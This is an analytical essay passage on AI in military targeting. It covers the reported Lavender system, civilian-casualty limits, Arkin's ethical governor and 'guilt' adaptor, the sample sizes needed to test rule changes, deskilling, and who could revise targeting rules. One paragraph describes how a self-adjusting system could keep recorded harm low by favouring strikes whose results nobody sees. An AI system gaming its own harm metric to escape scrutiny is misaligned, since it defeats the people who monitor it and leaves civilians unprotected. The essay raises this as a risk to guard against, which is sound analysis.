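Lavender, an Israeli system, reportedly had a larger part in choosing whom to attack. Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *'Lavender'*, an April 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call. They said the system used surveillance data to rate how likely people in Gaza were to be militants, and at one point had marked as many as 37,000. An officer might spend 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. The army had checked a sample and found about 90 percent of the identifications correct. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people were marked by mistake.

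People set the limit on civilian deaths. Early in the war, the officers said, the army permitted strikes that would kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. These limits resemble the non-combatant cutoff values that US commands once used. Those who set the limits assumed that the target was a militant, so when Lavender was wrong, a strike within the limit could kill 20 people for no military gain.

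The Israeli military denied that it uses AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack, and said analysts must examine each target independently. It also said it does not carry out strikes when it expects excessive civilian harm. It later acknowledged to The New York Times that its rules had changed after 7 October but maintained that its methods were lawful. The denial directly contradicts the officers on how heavily the military relied on Lavender's ratings, but it does less to dispute that commanders decided how many civilian deaths to accept.

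A lower limit of that kind would probably not have saved the children in Minab, because planners who believed the building was a naval facility would have expected few or no civilian deaths. A better check on labels would have helped the children, but it would not have lowered the number of civilians an Israeli officer could knowingly put at risk to kill a correctly identified militant.

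## Whether a targeting system could revise its own limits

People set the civilian death limits that Israeli officers described, and presumably also chose how readily the check that Palantir added to Maven raises a flag. Software might set such numbers itself by comparing each strike's results with what planners expected. But ISAF's generals did more than change numbers, so whether a targeting system could revise its own limits depends on what kind of revision we expect from it.

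### Thresholds, rules and purposes

The simplest revision adjusts a threshold within an existing rule, such as the number of expected civilian deaths at which a strike needs a general's approval. A more demanding revision adds a new rule, such as a ban on bombing a house while troops can still withdraw. The most far-reaching revision changes the purpose of the rules, as when a commander stops judging his campaign by how many insurgents it kills and starts judging it by whether villagers cooperate.

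Software can adjust a threshold using only records of how the current rule is working. To propose a new rule, it has to find a distinction that the current rule doesn't make. A change of purpose alters what counts as a good result. Strike records can't determine what that should be, because people must decide what they want before they can say whether the records show success.

McChrystal's July 2009 directive was mainly a new rule, because it added withdrawal to the alternatives troops had to consider before bombing a compound. Changing a number in McKiernan's order would not have added that requirement.

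The directive also addressed purpose. Garamone quotes McChrystal's call for a "cultural shift" in the force. But McNeill had given much the same reasons in 2007, so McChrystal was giving more weight to an existing purpose. His limits on night raids show a change in purpose more clearly, because in setting them he put Afghans' resentment ahead of the casualty figures.

### Arkin's ethical adaptor

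Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, designed a weapon system that tightens its own limits, in research that the US Army helped fund. The design appeared in *An ethical adaptor* (2009), five months after McChrystal's directive. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) explains how the design fits with a second component, the ethical governor.

The governor checks each attack before the robot fires. It applies prohibitions and obligations that people wrote from the law of war and the rules of engagement. An attack must violate no prohibition and be required by at least one obligation. The governor then searches the available weapons, aiming patterns and release points for the combination most likely to destroy the target with the least collateral damage. If the harm would still be disproportionate, the governor blocks the attack. In one simulation,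 a drone found enemy fighters at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because it treated the cemetery as a protected cultural site.

After the robot fires, it uses its own sensors, reports from troops on the ground and any other intelligence to estimate the harm, and the adaptor compares this estimate with the governor's forecast. If the harm exceeds the forecast by more than a set margin, the adaptor adds to a running total that Arkin and colleagues call "guilt", though they don't suggest that the robot feels anything. Criticism from a human operator can also raise the total.

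The amount of guilt added is a × (β − θ), where β is the weighted sum of the different kinds of harm and θ is a starting threshold for the robot. The factor a is 1 for missions of low importance, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high, so the same deaths add half as much guilt on a mission of high importance as on one of low importance.

Arkin and colleagues work through a scenario, leaving θ out, in which an unmanned helicopter armed with guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun patrols two zones on a mission of medium importance. In the first zone, the helicopter forecasts no civilian deaths and no excessive damage to buildings, then bombs an enemy unit. Ground troops later find two dead civilians, and the helicopter's sensors show a badly damaged building nearby. The researchers score the deaths and the damage as each one step worse than forecast.

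| Kind of harm | Amount | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | 0 | Infinite | 0 |
| Civilian casualties | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Civilian casualties beyond what the target's importance allows | 1 step | 50 | 50 |
| Building damage beyond what the target's importance allows | 1 step | 25 | 25 |

0.75 × (0 + 2 + 50 + 25) = 57.75

This total exceeds the threshold for guided bombs, the most destructive class of weapon, so the adaptor disables them for the rest of the mission. In the second zone the helicopter has to use its Hellfires, which also cause more civilian casualties than forecast. The total reaches its maximum of 100, and the adaptor disables every weapon. The helicopter can still fly reconnaissance, but it can't fire again until either an operator overrides the lock and accepts responsibility or people review its conduct after it returns.

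The scenario shows that the mechanism runs as designed in a simulator. It isn't evidence that the adaptor would save civilians, because Arkin and colleagues used arbitrary placeholders for all the values. They also assume that a robot can reliably tell fighters from civilians, which they concede was beyond the technology of the time in most situations. Even in the scenario, disabling the bombs didn't prevent the second group of casualties.

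The guilt total can't fall during a mission unless an operator intervenes, so the adaptor can tighten limits but not loosen them. All it can do is disable weapons, so it can't reinterpret the limits either. If a robot bombed a family's compound, it might lose its large bombs everywhere, even against fighters in an otherwise empty valley, but keep the missiles it could fire into the next compound. McChrystal left his troops all their weapons but restricted where and when they could use them. Someone has to notice what the harmful strikes had in common before a rising total can lead to a rule like his. Arkin and colleagues intended the review after a mission to do this and add new prohibitions to the governor's list, but they had not built that part.

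*Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?*, published by the technology ethics institute IEET, objects that programmed guilt takes effect only after the weapon has committed an atrocity. That is true, but ISAF's generals also tightened their rules after civilians had died, and the governor is there to prevent the first mistake. A more serious weakness is that the adaptor responds to harm only when it exceeds the forecast. If the governor forecasts ten civilian deaths and allows the strike, and ten civilians die, the adaptor isn't triggered, so it would do very little to correct a force that knowingly accepted heavy civilian losses.

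### Causes of harm that software could catch

*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022), a CNA study, examines the causes of civilian deaths using about 2,000 incidents from several wars. It separates cases in which troops attacked civilians by mistake from cases in which they attacked a real target and hit civilians nearby. The military had assumed that nearly all the civilian harm in Afghanistan was of the second kind, but about half of it came from mistaken identity. Lewis and Ilachinski think this is why early efforts to reduce civilian harm failed, since more accurate bombs don't protect civilians whom a drone crew has mistaken for insurgents.

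They recommend starting with four alerts. One would warn that people have entered the target area, which crews often miss because they zoom in just before firing. Another would compare the images used for a collateral damage estimate with newer ones and point out changes, such as extra cars beside a building. A third would warn that a camera has begun following a different vehicle from the one that analysts identified. The fourth would identify protective symbols such as the red cross, which are harder to see through an infrared camera.

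Lewis and Ilachinski used their own judgment to match these tools to the causes of harm and did not test the tools, although they report that Australia's armed forces had run field experiments on recognising symbols. They also ask whether AI could have prevented the Kabul drone strike of August 2021. An alert about people entering the courtyard might have led the crew to pause. But the main mistake was taking an aid worker for a bomber, and preventing that would have required something else, such as a map of civilian sites showing that one of his stops was an aid group's office.

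These alerts help people follow existing limits, as Palantir's new check in Maven does, but none of them revises a limit. Lewis and Ilachinski do point to one task that suits automatic adjustment. Militaries don't use the results of real strikes to correct their models for estimating collateral damage. Software could do that continuously, and raise the estimate for a type of house if families in such houses kept dying in strikes that planners had thought safe.

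Devising new rules is harder for a targeting system. Lewis and Ilachinski thought that AI was poorly suited to considering tactical alternatives, or to planning operations to keep troops out of situations where they need heavy firepower, because both tasks are too open-ended. The 2009 directive asked patrol leaders to consider such alternatives. But this judgment about AI dates from February 2022, before ChatGPT. RAND's *Bridging Tech and Humanity* (2023) suggested that broadly trained models could fill gaps in human analysts' thinking, though only as a supplement to the analysts. By 2026, according to Military Times, a language model was drafting legal justifications for targets in Maven, and drafting a new restriction is not obviously harder.

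Some new rules are also easy to think of once someone has sorted the incidents. Analysts reviewing cases from 2009 and 2010 saw that troops had become more careful about bombing compounds but were still calling in air strikes on groups of people outdoors. Later guidance made clear that the same care applied to these groups. Software that grouped incident reports by type of target could plausibly have found this pattern and suggested the change, but it would be much harder to show that the change had worked.

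### How many strikes a test needs

Suppose that under a system's current rule one strike in 100 harms civilians, and that a stricter version would halve this to one in 200. The system has to make enough strikes under each version to tell the improvement from luck. A conventional test gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time when nothing has changed, counting errors in both directions, and detects a real change of this size 80 percent of the time. These two standards supply the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the usual formula for comparing two proportions:

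strikes under each rule = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The shares of harmful strikes, p₁ and p₂, are 0.01 and 0.005:

7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.004975) ÷ 0.000025 ≈ 4,700

NATO counted 3,531 air strikes in Afghanistan in the first half of 2012. At that pace, trying both versions would take about 16 months, longer than McChrystal was in command.

That calculation assumes that the system learns of every harmful strike. In Afghanistan, aerial video had missed the civilian casualties in 19 of 21 confirmed incidents. If sensors miss nine harmful strikes in ten under both rules, the recorded shares fall to 0.001 and 0.0005:

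7.84 × (0.000999 + 0.00049975) ÷ 0.00000025 ≈ 47,000

The comparison would now take more than 13 years, about as long as ISAF existed. A faster campaign, like the opening attack on Iran, would shorten the comparison, but about 47 of the 4,700 strikes under the old rule would still harm civilians.

The test is much quicker where harm is common. Khan and Gopal found that about one in five coalition strikes around Mosul had killed civilians. Detecting a fall from one in five to one in ten takes about 200 strikes under each rule, provided someone checks the sites as carefully as Khan and Gopal did.

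ISAF's commanders acted without this kind of proof. In January 2011 CNA's analysts told ISAF that harm rates were rising in several types of operation. ISAF made changes, and the rates came back down. Lewis and Ilachinski present this as a success, and it may have been, but rates often fall after a bad month even if nobody acts.

People can learn from explanations as well as from statistics. Once Canadian soldiers heard that drivers took a green laser as a signal to go, they could see the problem without observing thousands more cars. Software that could read interviews and complaints might learn this way too, which would make the sample size less of a barrier, but someone would still have to conduct the interviews.

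### Gaps in the record

Waiting longer doesn't help if sensors miss more cases under one rule than under the other. A stricter rule might shift strikes into valleys that patrols can't reach, and recorded harm would fall even if real harm didn't. The best remedy is to send people to a random sample of sites and to collect reports from hospitals, relatives and aid groups. The result would then no longer depend on where the sensors work well. But if people thoroughly checked one strike in ten, the comparison would need about 47,000 strikes under each rule to produce 4,700 checks.

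Some harm also appears late. Condra and colleagues found that insurgent violence peaked 16 weeks after ISAF harmed civilians in a district. Lewis and Ilachinski note that damage to power and water supplies can affect many people for a long time. Arkin's adaptor works within a single mission and would miss these effects. A headquarters could keep each strike's record open for a year, but by then the enemy's methods and the force's own rules might have changed.

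A system that adjusts itself to keep recorded harm low can do so by favouring strikes whose results nobody will see. It might choose cloudy nights or districts without ground troops, even though no engineer intended this. Arkin's adaptor avoids this problem because people choose its settings, but he and his colleagues suggest that a learning method could choose many of them in future.

The force can remove much of this reward by having separate staff do the counting, and by recording unchecked strikes as unknown, as Sewall and Lewis recommended for ISAF. Suppose a unit makes 100 strikes, checks 20 at random, and finds that two harmed civilians. If it counts the other 80 as harmless, its rate of harm is 2 percent. If it assumes that the other 80 harmed civilians at the same rate as the ones it checked, the rate is 10 percent, and skipping checks no longer makes the unit look better. This works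 only if neither the unit nor the software chooses which strikes to check.

Strike records also can't show what would have happened if the force had fired when it held back, or held back when it fired. A restriction prevents the strikes that would have shown whether it was needed, and ISAF is not known to have kept records of refused requests. Engineers could simulate the missing strikes, but the simulation would rely on damage models that nobody has corrected against real results. It would be better to log each refusal, along with who was in the building, what the gunmen did next and whether any soldiers were hurt. A headquarters could also introduce a new rule in some districts before others and compare them. Troops in the stricter districts might reasonably object, though they would have no more reason to than troops in ISAF's stricter brigades did.

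### An enemy that adapts

A rule may stop working once the enemy understands it. If insurgents learn that a patrol will withdraw when they fire from an occupied house, they have a reason to use occupied houses. They could also exploit Arkin's adaptor, which can disable a robot's weapons in response to reports of civilian deaths, by inventing such reports or putting civilians in danger to produce real ones.

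Keeping the exceptions secret, as ISAF did, helps only a little. Insurgents could still infer some of them from how patrols behaved, and they could infer a machine's threshold the same way if it never changed.

A system could notice such changes sooner if several commands or allies pooled their data, since five forces of equal size could gather data on 4,700 strikes in a fifth of the time. Data from earlier wars would add more strikes, but against enemies who fought differently. Existing collections are also less useful for this purpose. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* sorts more than 2,000 incidents into 12 pathways to harm, but civilians were hurt in every incident. These incidents can be used to identify what goes wrong, but not to calculate how often it goes wrong under a given rule, because that would also require data on strikes that harmed nobody.

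### Changes that may only tighten

A designer could allow software to tighten a limit but never to loosen it, because the data will often be misleading. Arkin and colleagues defend their adaptor on the grounds that uncertain or inaccurate results can only make the robot less destructive. If the software misreads the evidence, it holds fire when it could have attacked, and it may still be able to attack the target later.

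But a tighter limit isn't always safer for civilians. Forces in Afghanistan stopped using warning shots because a few had hurt people, and according to Lewis and Ilachinski, analysis showed that stopping led to a net increase in civilian harm. Software that could only tighten its limits might have banned the shots for the same reason, and could not then have allowed them again.

Mistakes would also build up. Suppose a system tests its rule every month, and chance alone makes the rule look too loose in 2.5 percent of tests. Over two years, the system would have about a 45 percent chance of needlessly tightening the rule at least once, and nothing would undo the change. Soldiers can also become too cautious without software. US officials told The Irish Times that some troops had avoided calling in aircraft even when it was appropriate, and that Petraeus's 2010 directive might address this.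 A more workable version would let software tighten a limit temporarily and leave people to decide whether to keep it, although the temporary limit could still lead to deaths if a patrol needed help.

### Choosing what to minimise

Even with better data, someone would still have to choose the software's goal. Lewis and Ilachinski track the share of strikes that harm civilians, which is a sensible warning sign but a poor choice as the software's only goal. If five strikes in 100 harm civilians and the force adds 100 strikes on empty desert, the share falls from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, but the same number of civilians are hurt. Minimising total deaths avoids that problem, but the surest way to minimise them is never to fire, so the software would also need a value for what each strike achieves and for the soldiers it protects.

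The weights in Arkin's scenario are only placeholders, but they illustrate such a choice. A single friendly casualty raises guilt to its maximum, while a civilian death within the limits set by the target's importance adds at most one point. Nobody could derive either number from strike records. McChrystal made the same kind of choice when he accepted more risk to his troops to keep Afghans' support.

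Law professor Peter Margulies proposes in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (2023) that a state aim to preserve or restore its own best past performance, which would set a goal without inventing a new number. Officials who wanted to change a policy would have to assess its effects on civilians, explain their reasons, and take comments from other parts of government and from outside groups. He wrote this for governments, but the same conditions could apply to changes proposed by software. They would also let a limit be loosened if someone could justify it, which a system like Arkin's can't allow.

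Margulies wants to base the benchmark mainly on good practices and use numbers as a supplement. That makes it harder to game but also harder to write into software. Officials would also have to decide which past performance applies. A force attacking a city could compare itself with ISAF in 2012 or with the coalition in Raqqa, and software given the Raqqa benchmark would treat far more civilian deaths as normal.

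## Who would revise the rules if machines chose the targets

If machines chose the targets, people would still have to decide how much risk soldiers should accept to protect villagers. The worry is that eventually nobody would be fit to make that decision. According to this argument, rules limiting force have come from people who took part in lethal decisions, which taught them things that reports leave out and made them care about the results. If machines chose the targets, people would no longer get this experience, so they would stop producing new rules.

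### The deskilling argument

This worry is based on the philosopher Shannon Vallor's *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013), which borrows the idea of deskilling from studies of factory work, where automated tools made machinists' skills redundant. Following Aristotle, Vallor argues that people acquire moral skills through practice, as they become honest by telling the truth. Soldiers learn to judge when to use lethal force by making such decisions, getting some wrong and hearing from people with better judgement. They lose that practice if machines make the decisions for them.

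Vallor doesn't think human supervision solves the problem. A supervisor who can overrule a machine needs experience making similar decisions, and can't get it in a force where nobody makes them any more. The supervisor may also have dozens of machines to watch and only a fraction of a second to object. Vallor accepts for the sake of argument that the machines might kill fewer civilians than soldiers would.

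Vallor's argument is about soldiers' character and how they apply rules, but it extends naturally to the writing of rules, because people usually discover that a rule is wrong when they try to apply it. In *Armed Robots and Military Virtue*, she adds that rules of engagement get some of their force from the expectation that soldiers have decent motives. Software can obey a limit without any motive, so more depends on the people who set the limit.

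Later writers apply the argument to software that only advises. Ringquist and Thompson, who teach US Army officers, argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (2026) that commanders and staff who keep deferring to software lose practical judgement, even if its advice is better than theirs. The ICRC's *Transcending weapon systems* (2024) also lists deskilling among the risks of such software. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* (2026), Güneysu expects the loss to take a long time, because soldiers learn military ethics by repetition on the job.

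These predictions are based on how people acquire skills. The closest measurements are of people using ordinary language models. According to Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026), Wharton researchers found that users spend less and less time checking a model's answers and follow its judgement even when they know it is wrong. This is evidence that people defer to a tool while they have it, but it doesn't show deskilling, which would mean that they judge worse once the tool is gone.

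Vallor treats automation's effect on soldiers' moral skills as an empirical question, and in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2014) she allows that technology could also improve those skills. She also notes that templates and decision trees can deskill soldiers without any automation. A tactical directive can do the same if officers treat it as a checklist, although McChrystal asked his troops to follow his intent.

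### Whether the rule-makers had taken part

The argument relies on two senses of "taking part", a broad one for its claim about history and a narrow one for its claim about automation. In the narrow sense, taking part means firing a weapon or requesting a strike. Generals and their staffs wrote the 2009 rules under pressure from outsiders, so most of the people who fired did not write them. In the broad sense, it means running a campaign and being accountable for the people it kills. McChrystal took part in that sense, but so would a general whose software chose the targets.

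The best reply is that generals were once junior officers. Kolenda directed air strikes from a ridge two years before he drafted McChrystal's assessment. An officer who rose through a force where software had always chosen the targets would have no such experience to draw on. If this is right, the damage would appear only decades after automation, when the last officers with that experience had retired. The commanders who defended the civilian harm programme in 2025 belong to a generation that fought in Iraq and Afghanistan, so their defence of it is not evidence against this argument.

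But taking part in war doesn't reliably teach restraint. Experience in the field also led soldiers to demand looser rules. Vallor's examples of military virtue include Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot who landed between fleeing villagers and advancing US troops during the My Lai massacre of 1968. The soldiers who killed at least 347 unarmed people there were fighting in the same war. *Tools of war and virtue* (Hovd, 2023) points to Thompson's disciplined upbringing, his church and his family's opposition to racism as sources of his courage.

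War can also damage the judgement it is supposed to train. *A Taste of Armageddon*, an article on autonomous weapons and military ethics, treats moral injury, the lasting harm that killing can do to a soldier's mind, as a deterioration of character. If that is correct, a force that spared some soldiers from having to kill might have more people fit to write its rules.

### What people can learn without firing

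Hovd mainly objects that Vallor treats military virtue as a special kind that only war can teach. Civilian control of the military would then make little sense, because most legislators have never fought. This is a good objection to the claim that only combat can teach restraint. But in her 2013 paper, Vallor calls for practice in decisions of the same "or a similar kind", so she can accept that people learn some of the skill outside combat.

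Hovd also retells a story from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger. In 2004 Scharre's sniper team was hiding near the Afghan border with Pakistan when a girl of five or six came towards them with some goats. She was a lookout for the Taliban. Scharre writes that the law technically allowed the team to shoot her, yet nobody suggested it, even when they later discussed why the mission had failed.

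The snipers hardly needed practice in lethal decisions to know that shooting her would be wrong, which supports Hovd. But the story also shows a problem that automation adds, since no one had to write a rule for that team, while someone would have to write one for a machine or at least train it to behave as if it had one. Machines would therefore need more written limits on force than soldiers do, including rules for situations that no officer had thought to mention.

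Much of what ISAF learned about restraint came from people who weren't firing at the time. Kolenda learned from village elders, Canadian troops learned from the Afghans who explained the green laser, and analysts learned by comparing checkpoint reports. These lessons depended on contact with Afghans or on records from many incidents. A force could keep both after automating its targeting, and leaving targeting to people doesn't guarantee either. In Raqqa, people chose the targets, but few Americans were on the ground and nobody used the casualty data to look for trends.

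Watching from a distance is a poor substitute for that contact. The drone crews in Kabul had hours of video of Zemari Ahmadi, but they needed someone who could explain what he was doing.

Hovd thinks deskilling is most likely to come from a change in what the military can do as an institution, and that leaders are more at risk than operators. One such change is scale, because a force with autonomous weapons can carry out many more strikes without recruiting more people. Each strike might pass review while nobody judges the campaign as a whole. His example is the American drone campaign against the Taliban and al-Qaeda. Officials defended it by pointing out that the strikes were targeted and that the United States had long used air strikes against enemy leaders, but they left out what it was like to live with armed aircraft always overhead. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) raises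 a similar concern, that automation in long, limited wars can cause suffering that the institutions responsible don't grasp.

Hovd's version fits the record better than Vallor's. In Raqqa, people approved the strikes, but no headquarters managed the total harm, and a patrol leader's experience wouldn't have taught anyone how to manage it.

### How far people are leaving the decision

The US military is preparing for machines to choose more of its targets. According to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

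On 30 September Hegseth created Project Agincourt, which is to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027 (National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*). In December, Vincent reported that the project's leaders had issued further guidance (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

People can also get out of practice while still approving every strike. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a screen on which software highlights one building while aircraft have minutes of fuel left. The commander still decides, but only about the option the software put forward. McChrystal's directive made patrol leaders search for alternatives to a bomb, but the commander in Talbert's scene gets no practice at that.

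Official policy might not reflect the change. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons doesn't cover software that only recommends targets or ranks courses of action.

### Who could write a new rule

In a hypothetical war, software picks targets from drone video while a person watches but seldom intervenes. In one farming district, the software classifies men who dig beside roads at night as bomb-layers. Some are, but others are farmers clearing irrigation ditches while it is cool. A sensible new rule would forbid a strike on a man who is digging unless the video shows him putting something in the hole.

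The **commander** of the campaign could order this the same day. He would know the deaths were hurting his campaign because the provincial governor would be complaining. He would also have a reason to act, since the 2026 doctrine keeps commanders responsible for the effects of strikes in their area and for compliance with the law. But if the system had recorded the dead as bomb-layers, he might believe the record over the governor.

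A commander might also use the system as a pretext for giving up responsibility, which Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, considers the most pressing ethical risk. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield* describes a related fear, that people who can blame a machine will take less care. An Autonomous Warfare Command could make it easier to avoid responsibility if it controlled the software while a regional commander ran the war. The regional commander would hear a governor's complaint, but someone else would have to change the system. The command is still only a proposal, so it is unclear how the two would share authority. A defence secretary can also overrule commanders even when they are united, as the 2025 poll showed.

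Civilian harm analysts would be the most likely to spot the pattern, because their job is to look for patterns. ProPublica reports that the programme's staff sometimes acted as a red team and pushed back on planned strikes. The analysts could advise the commander to adopt the digging rule but couldn't order it.

They would also need reports to analyse. Admiral Cooper said in May 2026 that he knew of one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions used against Iran, according to The Intercept. Software could help a small staff analyse the reports it receives, but it couldn't assess deaths that nobody had reported. In an Army exercise, the Center's AI assistant reportedly cut the time needed to produce civilian assessments by 97 percent.

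A **military lawyer** would know whether the strikes were legal and would have a professional duty to object if they weren't. But the digging rule might be stricter than the law requires, in which case the lawyer could recommend it only as policy. Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, reports that existing law makes commanders responsible for targeting but sets no explicit limits on where they can use AI in the process. A lawyer could still argue that the duty to verify targets requires a better check on men who dig. That argument would be much stronger with evidence that farmers were dying, but they would be recorded in the targeting file as bomb-layers.

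The **software vendor** might know better than anyone what makes the system label a man as a bomb-layer, and could write the new check. Vallor doubts that engineers could learn the moral expertise for this work from textbooks or even simulators, which she thinks lack the gravity of real decisions. Hovd worries less, because he thinks ethical knowledge can move from soldiers into design and institutions without being lost. Hovd seems right about the digging rule, since an engineer who has never seen a battlefield could write it after someone explained irrigation. Vallor's doubt applies more to decisions such as how much danger a patrol should accept to protect the farmers.

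A vendor may seek limits to protect its reputation or contracts, or on principle, but its power depends on the customer. Anthropic, whose model the Pentagon used in Iran operations, insisted that AI isn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. This led to a legal battle with the Pentagon, and Hegseth called the company's chief executive an "ideological lunatic". Companies can also be wrong about what a war requires, and voters can't remove them if their limits lead to soldiers' deaths.

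**Legislators** would probably hear about the farmers from reporters or aid groups. Public anger can push them to act, and after the Minab strike 11 senators wrote to Hegseth about civilian deaths in Iran. Legislators control funding and write the laws, and the Senate would have to confirm the four-star general in charge of an Autonomous Warfare Command.

A rule about digging is poorly suited to a statute because it might need to change with the season. But legislators can require the military to look for its mistakes. In the opinion essay *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson complains that nothing requires a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. Congress could write that requirement without knowing about irrigation. It would need to define grave harm carefully, because the deaths of farmers killed one at a time might never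 trigger a pause.

The **farmers' families** know what the men were doing, and outside investigators can ask them. The families have the strongest reasons to want the rule changed but no authority to change it. Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents of civilian harm in Iran, while Cooper mentioned a single active investigation. Some outside reports will be wrong, and a family may deny that a relative was planting a bomb. But without these accounts, the other five groups could study the same mislabelled deaths and conclude that the system was working well.

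The people who know most about the farmers and the people who can issue the order are therefore at opposite ends of a chain of communication. Automation alone wouldn't break that chain, but the 2025 staff cuts, a human decision, had already removed most of the analysts in the middle.

### Logs and uniform rules

Automation could make the rules easier to revise in some ways. It could close gaps like those in ISAF's records, because a targeting system could automatically store the images it used, the label it gave each person, the targets it rejected and the time a reviewer spent before approving a strike. If families reported ten dead farmers, an analyst could search for every strike on a man who was digging and see how much the cases had in common. Vallor suggests that AI could similarly improve soldiers' skills by giving them feedback on how their decisions compare with military ideals of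 restraint.

A changed rule could also reach every machine at once. McChrystal had to repeat his directive in briefings and on visits, and some units still received a distorted version. Some of ISAF's officers added their own restrictions because they feared an investigation, which software wouldn't do. If engineers wrote the digging rule correctly, it could apply across the country that night.

The same uniformity makes a mistake more dangerous. Suppose ten brigades each have a one in ten chance of misreading a new order. On average one will get it wrong, and comparing it with the other nine will help reveal the error. If all ten rely on one software update with the same chance of being wrong, there is a one in ten chance that they all get it wrong together, leaving no correct brigade for comparison. A headquarters could reduce this risk by introducing the update in a few districts first,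 but it would lose the speed of updating every brigade at once.

A more basic limit is that logs contain only what someone designed the system to record. The entry for a dead farmer might include the time, his position, the label "bomb-layer" and a confidence of 87 percent, but not that he was clearing a ditch, because the system had no category for that. Likewise, a log from a Canadian checkpoint would have shown drivers continuing after the green signal without showing that they thought green meant go.

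Better explanations from the software may not fill this gap. Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* quotes the US military's research agency DARPA as promising systems that can "explain their rationale", and criticises this as part of an idealised picture. Even an accurate explanation would only cover why the system classified someone as a bomb-layer. It might help an engineer by showing that the system gave too much weight to the time of night, but it couldn't include a fact about farming that the system had never received.

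The record of human approval has a similar weakness, since a click after 20 seconds doesn't show whether the reviewer considered another explanation. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate*, Oliverio (2026) reported that critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate. At that speed, the log would contain thousands of approvals, but very few would show that the reviewer had exercised judgement.

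Logs are most useful to someone who already has a reason to doubt them. An investigator with a family's account could look up the strike, check whether the video shows a ditch, and search for similar cases. The military would have to share the log to make this possible, and after Minab it let only a handful of its own officers see its inquiry's findings.
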